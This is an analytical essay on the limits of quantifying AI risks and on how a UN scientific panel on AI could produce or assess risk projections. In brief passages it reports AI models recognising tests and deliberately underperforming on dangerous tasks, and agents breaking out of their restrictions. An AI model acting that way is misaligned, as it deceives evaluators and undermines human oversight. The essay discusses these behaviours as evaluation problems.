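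They reply that a risk model only has to give people enough information to decide sensibly under uncertainty, not predict the future perfectly. That is fair, but a minister still needs some reason to think the information is better than a guess.

Climate modellers also project things that have not happened yet, such as the warming by 2100, but they can gradually check their projections against observed temperatures because the same physics already warms the planet a little in most years. Researchers cannot use even a thousand AI-assisted frauds to check an estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI, because fraud and loss of control have different causes.

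### Where records exist

Ozone, radiation, biodiversity and cancer research suggested four conditions for putting numbers on a harm. AI risks meet them to very different degrees.

| AI risk | Known mechanism | Measurable exposure | Bounded list of causes | Observable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and ordinary cyberattacks | Mostly | In part, since developers can't see how people use downloaded models | No, criminals also succeed without AI | Yes, but records rarely show AI's role |
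| Biological attacks | In part | In part | No | Very few cases |
| Loss of control | Disputed | Only where developers record what agents do | No | Smaller incidents, nothing severe |

Estimates of harm from fraud and cyberattacks are the easiest to check because victims, insurers and the police keep records. Modellers can backtest a risk model by running it on data from earlier years and comparing the result with what happened. But the workshop participants warned that sources differ widely on the damage. If a model estimates $60 million in damage for a year in which one database has $40 million and another has $120 million, nobody can tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. The public portals that track software flaws also don't usually record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. Records are therefore more useful for checking estimates of total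 cybercrime than estimates of AI's share of it.

Jackson and colleagues suggest a more specific test, in which modellers enter only the data available before a known AI-assisted campaign, such as the cyber-espionage operation GTG-1002, and see whether the model predicts it. This is worth doing, but one campaign is weak evidence. If one model gave it a 60% chance and another gave it 20%, the campaign would favour the first model by only three to one. Modellers who already know about the campaign may also build a model that happens to fit it.

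Severe loss of control has no precedent. Incidents such as the one at OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026 can show how often agents break out of their restrictions and how quickly people notice. But nobody has observed the steps from there to a disaster, so any estimate of their probability has to rest on argument.

### How an estimate can go wrong

Even for cyberattacks, there is no agreed list of the ways AI could cause harm, or an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Many current totals may therefore be lower bounds. Suppose a government sets a limit of $1 billion a year for damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the nine scenarios its experts have modelled add up to $700 million. The true total is under the limit only if everything the experts left out adds less than $300 million, and they have no estimate of that amount.

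A lower bound can still show that damage exceeds the government's limit. If the nine scenarios came to $1.2 billion, the government wouldn't have to list the rest. This works only if the nine figures aren't too high. Murray and colleagues' figures may be, because the researchers assume that attackers face no safeguards and that defenders don't react.

Attackers and defenders react to each other. If a bank learns to block fraudulent emails, the same criminals may be telephoning its customers with cloned voices a month later. A risk model of the email attack would then show less harm, although the customers were no better off. Modellers can build such reactions into the model, or simulate a large number of attackers and defenders who respond to one another. But each reaction needs its own estimates, and there is little evidence to base them on.

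Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to keep the risk model simple and revise it often. Most workshop participants wanted modellers to revise when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. A yearly report can't do this by itself, but the UN Panel's thematic briefs could. The participants also worried that the field has too little money to keep up.

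Estimates of uplift have another problem. They compare harm with AI to harm without it, and once most criminals use AI for something, there will be no current baseline showing how they would have done without it. According to the workshop paper, researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and give AI to only some of them. Such a trial can show whether AI helps people complete a task, but not whether it attracts more people to crime. Governments can sometimes manage without the baseline. A hospital preparing for ransomware needs to know how many attacks to expect, whether or not AI caused them. Officials need the baseline when they are deciding about AI itself, for example whether to restrict access to a model.

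The test results that go into a risk model are also becoming less reliable. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI models may be able to recognise a test and temporarily perform worse on dangerous tasks, whether instructed to or on their own. They can also memorise published answers, which raises their scores. A score of 40% on a hacking test could come from a model that can do 70% of the tasks, or from one that can do 20% and saw the answers to others in training.

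Researchers can deal with memorisation by keeping test questions secret. Hidden abilities are harder to find, although some researchers are trying to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Monitoring after release may also reveal them, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

Developers hold much of the data that outsiders would need for any of these checks. They largely design the safety tests for their own models, and the Panel notes that government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. A company could publish only the tests that went well. Even METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data, could not publish most of the evidence it found most useful.

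The workshop participants proposed publishing the main findings of a risk model and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for people who report a risk in good faith. One precedent is NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation, which was set up because companies hesitated to give their data directly to regulators. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These measures would help a lot with models that run on a company's own computers, but would reveal much less about open-weight models, which people can run without the developer knowing.

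Finally, publishing an estimate can change the behaviour it depends on, as with climate projections. Suppose a panel says there is a 20% chance that an AI-assisted attack will stop a country's payment system next year, and the banks then fix the flaw the attack would exploit. If nothing happens, nobody can tell whether 20% was too high or the warning worked. The panel can partly solve this problem with conditional projections, giving one figure for banks that act and another for banks that don't. It can later check the figure that matches what the banks did, but not the other one.

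### Are probabilities of catastrophe too unreliable to use?

These difficulties are worst for estimates of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should not base decisions on such probabilities at all. Their argument concerns how a forecaster can justify the number to a sceptic.

A forecaster can't base a probability of extinction through AI on similar past events, as a car insurer would, because nothing resembling it has ever happened. Nor can she calculate it from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of technological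 progress or of how governments will respond to it. The forecaster has only her own judgement, and she would have to ask people to trust her record.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster's record is useless here too. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, for there to be a 95% chance that the perfect forecaster gets the better score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

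That claim is too strong. The number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters should expect about three of them to happen. If her probabilities are right, there is only a 5% chance that none will happen, so seeing none would be fairly strong evidence that her figures are too high. Researchers could run this test on storms or bank failures, but not on extinction through AI. Skill at forecasting storms may not carry over to forecasting extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about the case they care about.

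#### The 2022 tournament

Their main evidence was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the likelihood of various dangers and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction through AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

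The answers may have depended on more than evidence. Readers who commented on the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that worries a good deal about extinction. They also discussed a survey in which members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between the two groups.

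#### Replies and later data

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities make disagreements clearer than words do, and that changes in a forecast are informative even if its level is doubtful. For example, Metaculus forecasters raised the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while journalists were still publishing confident predictions that it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but a weaker one for forecasting AI harms that, unlike the invasion, can't be confirmed or ruled out within months.

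Another benefit of numbers is that they can reveal contradictions, as an example in the post shows, apparently by accident. An imagined sceptic puts the risk of extinction through AI at one in a million. He thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times his original estimate. If he had only said "very unlikely", nobody could have found the contradiction. But this check can only catch people who contradict themselves, so the 3% and the 0.38% can both pass it.

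When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who relied on these estimates should prefer the superforecasters. That would have been the worse choice on AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

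The results also weaken the hope that forecasters' track records will show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. People who forecast short-term events well did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than people who forecast them badly. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. More questions will be settled in 2030, but for now a government can't use track records to choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

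Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against using a single probability of extinction to justify expensive restrictions, but they do not show that the risk is low. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That claim is just as hard to check, as one reader objected under the essay. Their proposal to favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates is reasonable, as long as the range includes high estimates. They do not object to forecasts of test scores or economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

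### What partial checks can show

Modellers who can't test a whole risk model can still find out which of its inputs matter. In a sensitivity analysis, they change one input at a time and see how much the estimate changes. Suppose an estimate moves only from $30 million to $35 million over the plausible range for how often phishing emails succeed, but from $10 million to $90 million over the plausible range for the number of criminals. Better data on phishing would then barely improve the estimate, so the modellers should find out more about the number of criminals. They can also repeat the analysis with answers from different experts. If the same inputs matter most each time, the model is stable. But a stable model can still be badly wrong, because it leaves out any attack that nobody thought of.

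Researchers can also test single parts of a risk model in experiments. AI developers and outside evaluators already run uplift studies, in which novices attempt a hacking challenge with the help of an AI model. Suppose modellers assume that AI raises a novice's chance of completing some step from 30% to 50%. A trial with 20 novices using AI and 20 working without it would be too small to confirm this, since chance alone often produces a gap that large. Each group would need about 90 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a perfect trial would not measure how many novices want to attack a hospital, or show whether the steps fit together as the modellers assumed.

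Researchers can also check the experts' answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares estimates from simulated experts with the published success rates of AI agents on hacking tests, and with the answers of two human panels whose studies came out after the AI models' training data ended. A close match with the success rates would show that simulated experts can judge how AI performs on tests, but a match with the panels would show only that they agree with humans, who may also be wrong.

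The simulated experts in the cyber study by Murray and colleagues were also more certain than the human experts, especially about the most capable AI. The human estimates spread further apart as the tasks got harder, which seems more reasonable. A panel that replaced its human experts with simulated ones could therefore get a narrower range of estimates without having learned anything.

#### Comparing several models

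The workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs many risk models instead of a single best one. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk modellers can't calculate such weights without outcomes to score the models against, but they can weight every model equally and examine where the results differ. If two models disagree mainly because one assumes that defenders react quickly, for example, researchers know to study how quickly defenders react. Agreement between models is less informative if they share data, and a few teams currently build most of them, often from the same hacking tests.

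Epidemiologists tried this kind of comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Shea, Borchering and colleagues asked 16 teams what would happen in a typical American county of 100,000 people under four rules for reopening workplaces (*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, 2023). The teams submitted results, discussed them and submitted again. The discussion helped immediately by revealing that some teams had been counting the days of closure from different dates.

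The 17 models' infection estimates differed widely, but the order of the four rules was mostly the same, and immediate reopening was the worst for infections in every model. Its combined median was 48,100 infections over six months, compared with 8,527 if workplaces stayed closed. Most single models showed less than half of the uncertainty in the combined result, so an official who had relied on one team would have been too confident.

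Shea and colleagues then looked at 84 real counties of about the right size that had kept their restrictions. The median number of reported deaths was 48. The combined projection had a median of 73, and its middle half ran from 12 to 228. That is a decent result for a new disease, though the range was so wide that the actual figure was likely to fall inside it. Because all these counties had stayed closed, the comparison tested only the projected total for that one rule, not the ranking of rules shared by the models.

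Models of other diseases show the same pattern. According to *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models*, Ebola models produced widely different totals but often ranked the control measures similarly. The workshop paper expresses hope for similar agreement on AI, and suggests that agreement on the ranking of measures may matter more for decisions than accurate totals.

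This hope is reasonable for measures with a simple effect, such as making one step of an attack harder. It is riskier for measures that affect both attackers and defenders, because modellers may not know whether these reduce harm overall, whereas epidemiologists knew that fewer contacts between people mean fewer infections. If every team leaves out the ways defenders use AI, every model will make restricting access to AI look beneficial, and the models will agree only because they share that omission.

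A ranking also can't show whether the best measure is worth its price. Suppose one model puts the expected harm from some attack at $10 million a year and another at $1 billion. Both rank the same security measure first, and in both it would halve the harm. The measure costs $20 million a year and would save $5 million a year under the first model or $500 million under the second. To decide whether to buy it, the government needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

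## Should an AI panel make projections, assess those of others, or leave them out?

When two estimates of damage differ a hundredfold, a panel can publish both and explain the difference, build its own model, or leave the figures to others. Researchers have proposed several ways to organise this work, but most focus more on who sits on the panel than on projections, so their proposals only partly answer the question.

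### What projections would add

To model how an AI capability leads to harm, experts have to write down their assumptions. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the 2026 workshop paper, this alone reveals gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks in an attack. A panel could therefore keep much of the benefit of a projection by publishing the steps and assumptions without an overall estimate.

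Stating assumptions only helps readers who see them, though. dpa-AFX's article *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* includes the UN Panel's projection about programming tasks but omits the condition that the current trend continues, which turns the projection into a forecast. That article and The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* both correctly report the Panel's figure for the American share of computing power, which was a measurement and had no condition to omit. A panel could reduce the problem by publishing projections in pairs, because a journalist who reports two different dates will probably explain why they differ.

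Projections could also help governments set limits on risk. California's law SB 53 already requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and the European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Most proposals for international treaties would instead limit the computation used in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists proposed limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Regulators can measure computation, but nobody can show that one of these limits is better than another without an estimate of how risk grows with computation.

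Current risk models leave out too many kinds of attack to settle that argument. But according to the workshop paper, rough or low estimates are good enough for deciding which safety measures to put first, so a panel could help set those priorities now and help with limits much later.

Governments could also make developers prove that their AI models are safe, as the campaigners Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose. A panel would then not have to show that the risk is high, but somebody would still have to decide how much proof is enough. Miotti and Wasil also accept, according to Scholefield and colleagues, that developers can't yet fully explain how their systems reach conclusions.

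Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University gives another reason for numbers in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. She wants the UN Panel to assess risk in a way it can repeat every year, since otherwise nobody can tell whether AI policies work. To judge a policy, governments also need a projection of what would have happened without it. Suppose damage from AI-assisted attacks rises from $5 billion to $8 billion in the year after a new security law. If a panel had projected $10 billion without the law, the law may have prevented $2 billion of damage. If the panel had projected $7 billion, the $8 billion would be evidence against the law. A bad projection will therefore mislead governments about their own policies.

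The most important argument is the one Ho and colleagues made about acting before dangers materialise. But people can argue for early action without any numbers. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's statement that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee is a reason for caution whatever the probability of disaster. Secretary-General Guterres also told governments at the launch that "we can no longer say we did not know".

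But a finance minister can't use it to decide how much to spend, or how soon. Even a rough projection would help with the timing. If a law takes two years to pass and a dangerous capability would arrive within 18 months at every plausible growth rate, ministers know they are late even without an exact date.

### What they could cost

Workshop participants doubted that more detailed risk models are worth building while data are scarce, because the extra detail may give a false sense of accuracy. Modellers also have to check how each pair of inputs is connected, and going from 5 inputs to 10 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

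A panel can often do without precise figures by working out which probability would change a decision. Suppose a security measure costs $1 billion and would prevent an attack that does $20 billion of damage. On average, the measure pays for itself if the chance of the attack is above 5%. If experts' estimates run from 10% to 40%, they disagree fourfold, but every estimate is above 5%. If the estimates run from 1% to 10%, whether the measure pays for itself depends on which estimate is right, and the panel can tell governments so. Governments would still have to choose, since some will pay extra to avoid a rare disaster.

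Numbers can also cause disputes that damage a panel's standing. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke warns that institutions between science and policy "lose authority and wither" if they fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy. A contested probability of catastrophe could easily upset that balance. But words cause disputes too. Pouget and colleagues report that Ireland's representative formally objected to the general tone of the interim AI Safety Report in 2024 as "excessively negative". Critics can argue more productively about a number, because they can name the input that seems wrong.

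Bommasani relays a criticism of the IPCC, that a panel seeking consensus tends to favour outcomes with numerical estimates, because experts can agree on those, and to give less attention to more extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel that published only agreed numbers might give exact figures for fraud and one vague sentence about catastrophe. The UN Panel's July report, with its many economic figures and unquantified warning, already slightly resembles this. A panel can correct the problem by also publishing the range of opinion on extreme risks, with the reasons for the highest and lowest estimates.

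Developers and governments will also try to influence the figures. The workshop participants expected frontier AI companies to present their risks conservatively, for commercial and geopolitical reasons. According to the paper, consensus has exposed the IPCC to political pressure, and IPCC reports have understated the pace of climate change. The claim about understatement is doubtful, at least for global temperature, because some of the old projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked were too high and others were too low.

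The concern about pressure is still reasonable, and AI experts may be less able to resist it than climate scientists. Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between experts and policymakers, but they note that an AI panel would lack the protection of a discipline as well established as climate science. A panel can at least make pressure easier to see if it publishes its methods and assumptions before anyone knows the results. A government that asks for a different growth rate after seeing the damage figure will then have to explain why.

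The UN Panel must also stay within its mandate. At its first meeting, Guterres told members that their work is scientific, whereas the advisory body that preceded them had done policy-oriented work (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). A projection with stated conditions is scientific in that sense, but the panel's restriction to existing research is still a reason not to build a new model.

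### Four ways to divide the work

The table compares four designs. In the examples that follow it, all figures and published wordings are invented.

| Design | Speed | Independence | Legitimacy | Access to data | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review and dialogue only | Fast, once studies exist | High | High | Mostly published research | Governments may prepare too late |
| Outside models and common scenarios | Slow in the first round | High if the teams have different funders | High if governments help choose the scenarios | What each team can obtain | Moderate, since other models may expose an error |
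| Own modelling staff | Slow to set up, then very fast | Depends on donors | Low among governments that distrust the UN | Good if companies share data in confidence | High, since one bad figure can discredit the whole panel |
| Separate bodies | Fast for the independent body | High for the independent body | High for the UN body | Good if companies trust the independent body | Moderate, since the UN body can reject a figure, but the reports may conflict |

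### A panel that only reviews evidence

The UN Panel is closest to this design today. Asked about AI-assisted cyberattacks, such a panel might publish:

"In five of seven trials, amateurs completed more steps of an attack with AI than without it. Estimates of last year's damage range from $3 billion to $9 billion, and few records show whether the attackers used AI. Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, mainly because they differ on how quickly companies will repair software."

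This is useful, and a government could check every sentence against a study. It could also draw on the last sentence in a policy dialogue by asking its own companies how fast they install repairs. But none of this helps an official drafting next year's security budget judge what 2028 may look like.

A panel that publishes no projections errs mostly by omission, and such errors are hard to notice. If damage reaches $40 billion in 2028, critics can't point to a wrong forecast, even though the panel may have had good reason to expect a sharp increase. The lack of projections also hurts some countries more than others. In Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill argues that the benefits of AI "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". The same is true of forecasts, because poor countries,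 unlike rich ones, usually can't hire their own modellers if the panel publishes none.

In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI that would mainly assess research. It might first write a conceptual framework, as the biodiversity platform IPBES did, so that experts from different fields use the same terms. Ho and colleagues were not confident the commission would work. They feared broad political representation could make it harder to reach meaningful agreement, and suggested that smaller, less official advisory panels might respond faster. Such panels could make projections more freely, but governments could ignore them more easily.

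#### A council of states that can change the wording

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) made a much more detailed proposal in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2025 while diplomats were negotiating the UN Panel's terms. Their panel would have 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government and, below them, four working groups on capabilities and risks, wider impacts, access to AI, and development goals. The schedule would be fast for a scientific panel, with each group publishing a report and an update every year and the experts combining these into one annual report.

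A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would sit above the experts. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote to the annual report. To change the experts' wording, the council would need a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. It would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by the same majority.

This would prevent a few delegations from forcing the experts to delete a figure, as they can at the IPCC. But it would also let 27 states on the council overrule the experts, whereas IPCC scientists can refuse a change that contradicts their report. The Group of 77 and China has 134 of the UN's 193 members. If its share of council seats matched its share of UN membership, the bloc would hold about 28 seats, enough to rewrite a sentence by itself. Its members often disagree, as Uruguay's separate position on human rights showed,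 so this might rarely happen. Still, the bloc would have an obvious reason to change a damage estimate that seemed to justify restricting AI exports to poorer countries.

Morse and colleagues suggest that the working group on risks could define risk and provide "possible thresholds", though they don't ask for projections as such. Scientists can estimate how much damage to expect at each threshold. The panel could avoid recommending a threshold by describing the consequences of several and leaving the choice to the council.

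Morse and colleagues proposed keeping employees of AI companies off the main committee, allowing up to three on each working group, and consulting an industry council at least three times a year. They thought companies might share more information if asked at regular intervals. For a panel that publishes risk estimates, this way of involving companies seems a better compromise than disclosure alone. The General Assembly did not adopt the council or the votes on wording, and it let employees of AI companies join the Panel.

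### A panel that assesses outside models

In the second design, the panel writes a few shared scenarios, independent teams run them through their own models, and the panel compares the results. The IPCC has worked roughly this way since 2006, and participants in the 2026 workshop found a similar body for AI appealing. Existing teams could do the calculations, so the panel would need only a small staff.

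Suppose governments want to know whether hospitals should have to install security repairs within 30 days. The panel defines two rates at which attacks may grow and asks five teams to run each of them with and without the deadline. It could then publish this table of projected damage in 2028:

| Growth in AI-assisted attacks | No deadline | 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| By half each year | $7–16 billion | $6–15 billion |
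| Doubling each year | $12–35 billion | $10–32 billion |

The ranges of $12–35 billion without the deadline and $10–32 billion with it overlap because the teams disagree about the total. If each team's own figure falls by between 5% and 20% with the deadline, all five agree that it helps. The panel would therefore have to publish the change within each model as well as the ranges, because a reader who saw only the ranges might conclude that the deadline makes no clear difference.

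The panel should also explain why the models differ. For example, one team may assume that criminals who can't attack hospitals will move on to schools. Governments could then ask for a third scenario in which schools have the same deadline as hospitals. The projections and the dialogue would then be part of the same process, much as they were when European negotiators used RAINS.

The design depends on comparable models. According to the workshop paper, teams may represent the same attack so differently that their results are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, modellers can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps real attackers take. No equivalent exists for biological attacks or loss of control. A panel could start with cyberattacks now, but for the other two it would first have to help researchers agree on what to model.

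Speed is another difficulty, because projections about AI would be useless if they took as long as climate modelling does. The comparison of COVID-19 models suggests that teams can work much faster if the scenarios are simple. The panel would probably have to limit itself to one or two questions a year.

Fournier-Tombs's advice also fits this design. She expects the UN Panel to begin with global risks and later examine how risks differ between countries. Outside observatories, such as those run by the OECD and UNESCO, could collect the same measurements in as many countries as possible for the Panel to use in its reports. Governments could also assess themselves using a common method, as they do for nuclear safety and civil aviation, though she warns that the quality of self-assessments varies.

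Her proposal would improve the data that modellers put into their projections, particularly for poorer countries. But Fournier-Tombs also writes that a country without much AI adoption does not have much AI risk, which is wrong for cyberattacks. Criminals abroad can use AI to attack a hospital whose staff have never used it. An observatory that measured only how many people use AI would rank a country with little adoption among the safest despite this risk.

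Using several outside teams limits the damage from a single bad model, but it doesn't fully protect the panel's reputation, as the IPCC found with RCP8.5. An AI panel should therefore print each team's name next to its result.

### A panel with its own modellers

A panel could instead hire modellers and produce one official estimate. On cyberattacks, it might publish:

"We expect AI-assisted attacks to do $19 billion of damage in 2028, with an 80% chance of between $8 billion and $30 billion. A 30-day deadline for hospitals would reduce the expected damage by $2 billion."

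The main advantage of a permanent modelling staff is that they could respond quickly. If a delegate at the Global Dialogue asked what would happen if the deadline also covered water companies, the staff could answer the next morning. Outside teams with other jobs could hardly promise that. Permanent staff could also revise the estimate as soon as a company released a much more capable model, instead of waiting for the next annual report.

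None of the proposals discussed here clearly recommends this design. The UN Panel would need a broader mandate and a team of modellers funded by donors. The workshop participants wanted outside evaluators to be able to challenge the people who build risk models. A panel that built the model, judged the evidence for it and presented the result to governments would be checking its own work.

Confidential data could make this problem worse. Companies might give the panel's staff records of how criminals use their AI models if the panel promises not to publish them. The panel's estimate would probably improve, but outsiders could no longer check it, and governments that already distrust the panel would have to take it on trust. With several outside models, those governments could at least choose which team to believe.

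An error would also do more harm to the panel's credibility. If the panel projected $19 billion in damage and the total came to $60 billion, opponents would cite the mistake to discredit everything else it published, including its work on child safety or the environment.

### Separate bodies for the two tasks

Pouget and colleagues' 2024 proposal is the clearest example of the fourth design. It would combine slow UN reports with a yearly independent report, and only the independent scientists would publish forecasts and scenarios.

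On cyberattacks, the independent scientists might write, "We estimate a 15% chance that AI-assisted attacks will do more than $50 billion of damage in 2028. Two of our 20 forecasters put the chance above 40%, because they expect criminals to run many AI agents at once."

The UN panel could respond in its report: "An independent group estimates a 15% chance of more than $50 billion in damage in 2028. Its data come mostly from North America and Europe. Hospitals in many other countries use older equipment, so their share of the damage may be larger than the group assumes."

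If the UN report assessed an independent group's estimate, governments would get a probability without having to approve it, and they would learn what it leaves out. If the estimate turned out badly wrong, the report would lose less credibility than if the UN panel had calculated it. The UN could also keep asking for better data from poorer countries while the independent group revised its estimate every year.

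Pouget and colleagues advised the UN against running a purely scientific process by itself. They feared it could dilute the discussion of AI risks and still fail to win the political support that comes from involving governments. The General Assembly chose a similar process, with mixed results so far. As Pouget and colleagues predicted, no government has to stand by the Panel's text. But despite its broad mandate, the Panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, one of the most serious risks of advanced AI.

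They also worried about how the UN and the independent group would work together. If either had to wait for the other, both would become slower. If the UN relied on the group alone, countries without members in it might reject the result. Pouget and colleagues suggested a written agreement under which the UN formally requests the annual report, but noted that a good report can be influential without such an agreement. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned, influenced the UN's work this way after 2006.

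Bengio's role in both existing bodies makes them less separate than the design requires. If both reached the same estimate, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked. The proposals also share contributors. Robert Trager of Oxford contributed to the Ho, Pouget and Morse proposals, and Bengio co-wrote Ho's.

#### NeurIPS as a place for scientists to agree

Bommasani would separate two other tasks, summarising evidence and working out what scientists agree on. He thinks the AI Safety Report is good at the first and should stick to it, and that scientists should do the second at NeurIPS, the largest annual conference on AI research. He wrote this before the UN had set up its Panel. He proposes a permanent working group, public debates, and surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The 2024 conference drew more than 16,000 people, so a survey could measure disagreement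 much better than a panel of 40 can.

His examples are narrow technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and what governments should measure when they set thresholds. The participants are well qualified to answer these, but much less qualified to estimate how many criminals will attack hospitals. Bommasani also acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on the AI industry for funding. A panel could use the surveys to judge the test results that go into a risk model, and ask other experts about crime and damage.

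Bommasani warns that parallel efforts to form a consensus may split the scientific community, whereas the workshop paper favours many parallel models. The two positions are compatible if several teams build models and one body compares them. If two bodies each claimed to speak for scientists and published different figures, a government that wanted to do nothing could quote the lower one and call the science unsettled.

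#### Who could host the independent body?

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts. They rated the network of national AI safety institutes strong at withstanding political disputes but weak in global membership. The OECD had a long record of producing annual expert reports but was unlikely to include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, did best on independence and was strong on membership, but often had to raise money for each project.

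The choice of host matters more now because the US government opposes the UN's role. Bommasani warned in 2025 that President Trump's remarks to the UN that September might jeopardize the Panel's role. The Panel has survived, but the US government might find a body outside the UN easier to accept. Such a body would need US acceptance because most of the computing power and many of the leading AI companies are American. But the Chinese government, whose country's companies build many of the other leading models, might not accept a host that suited the US, such as a network of institutes from friendly countries.

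Governments could partly avoid this problem by separating data collection from report writing. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would gather companies' records, remove sensitive details and pass on totals. An American and a Chinese intermediary could each count AI-assisted attacks by the same method. The modellers could then compare the two totals, and neither country's companies would have to open their records to the other side or to the UN.
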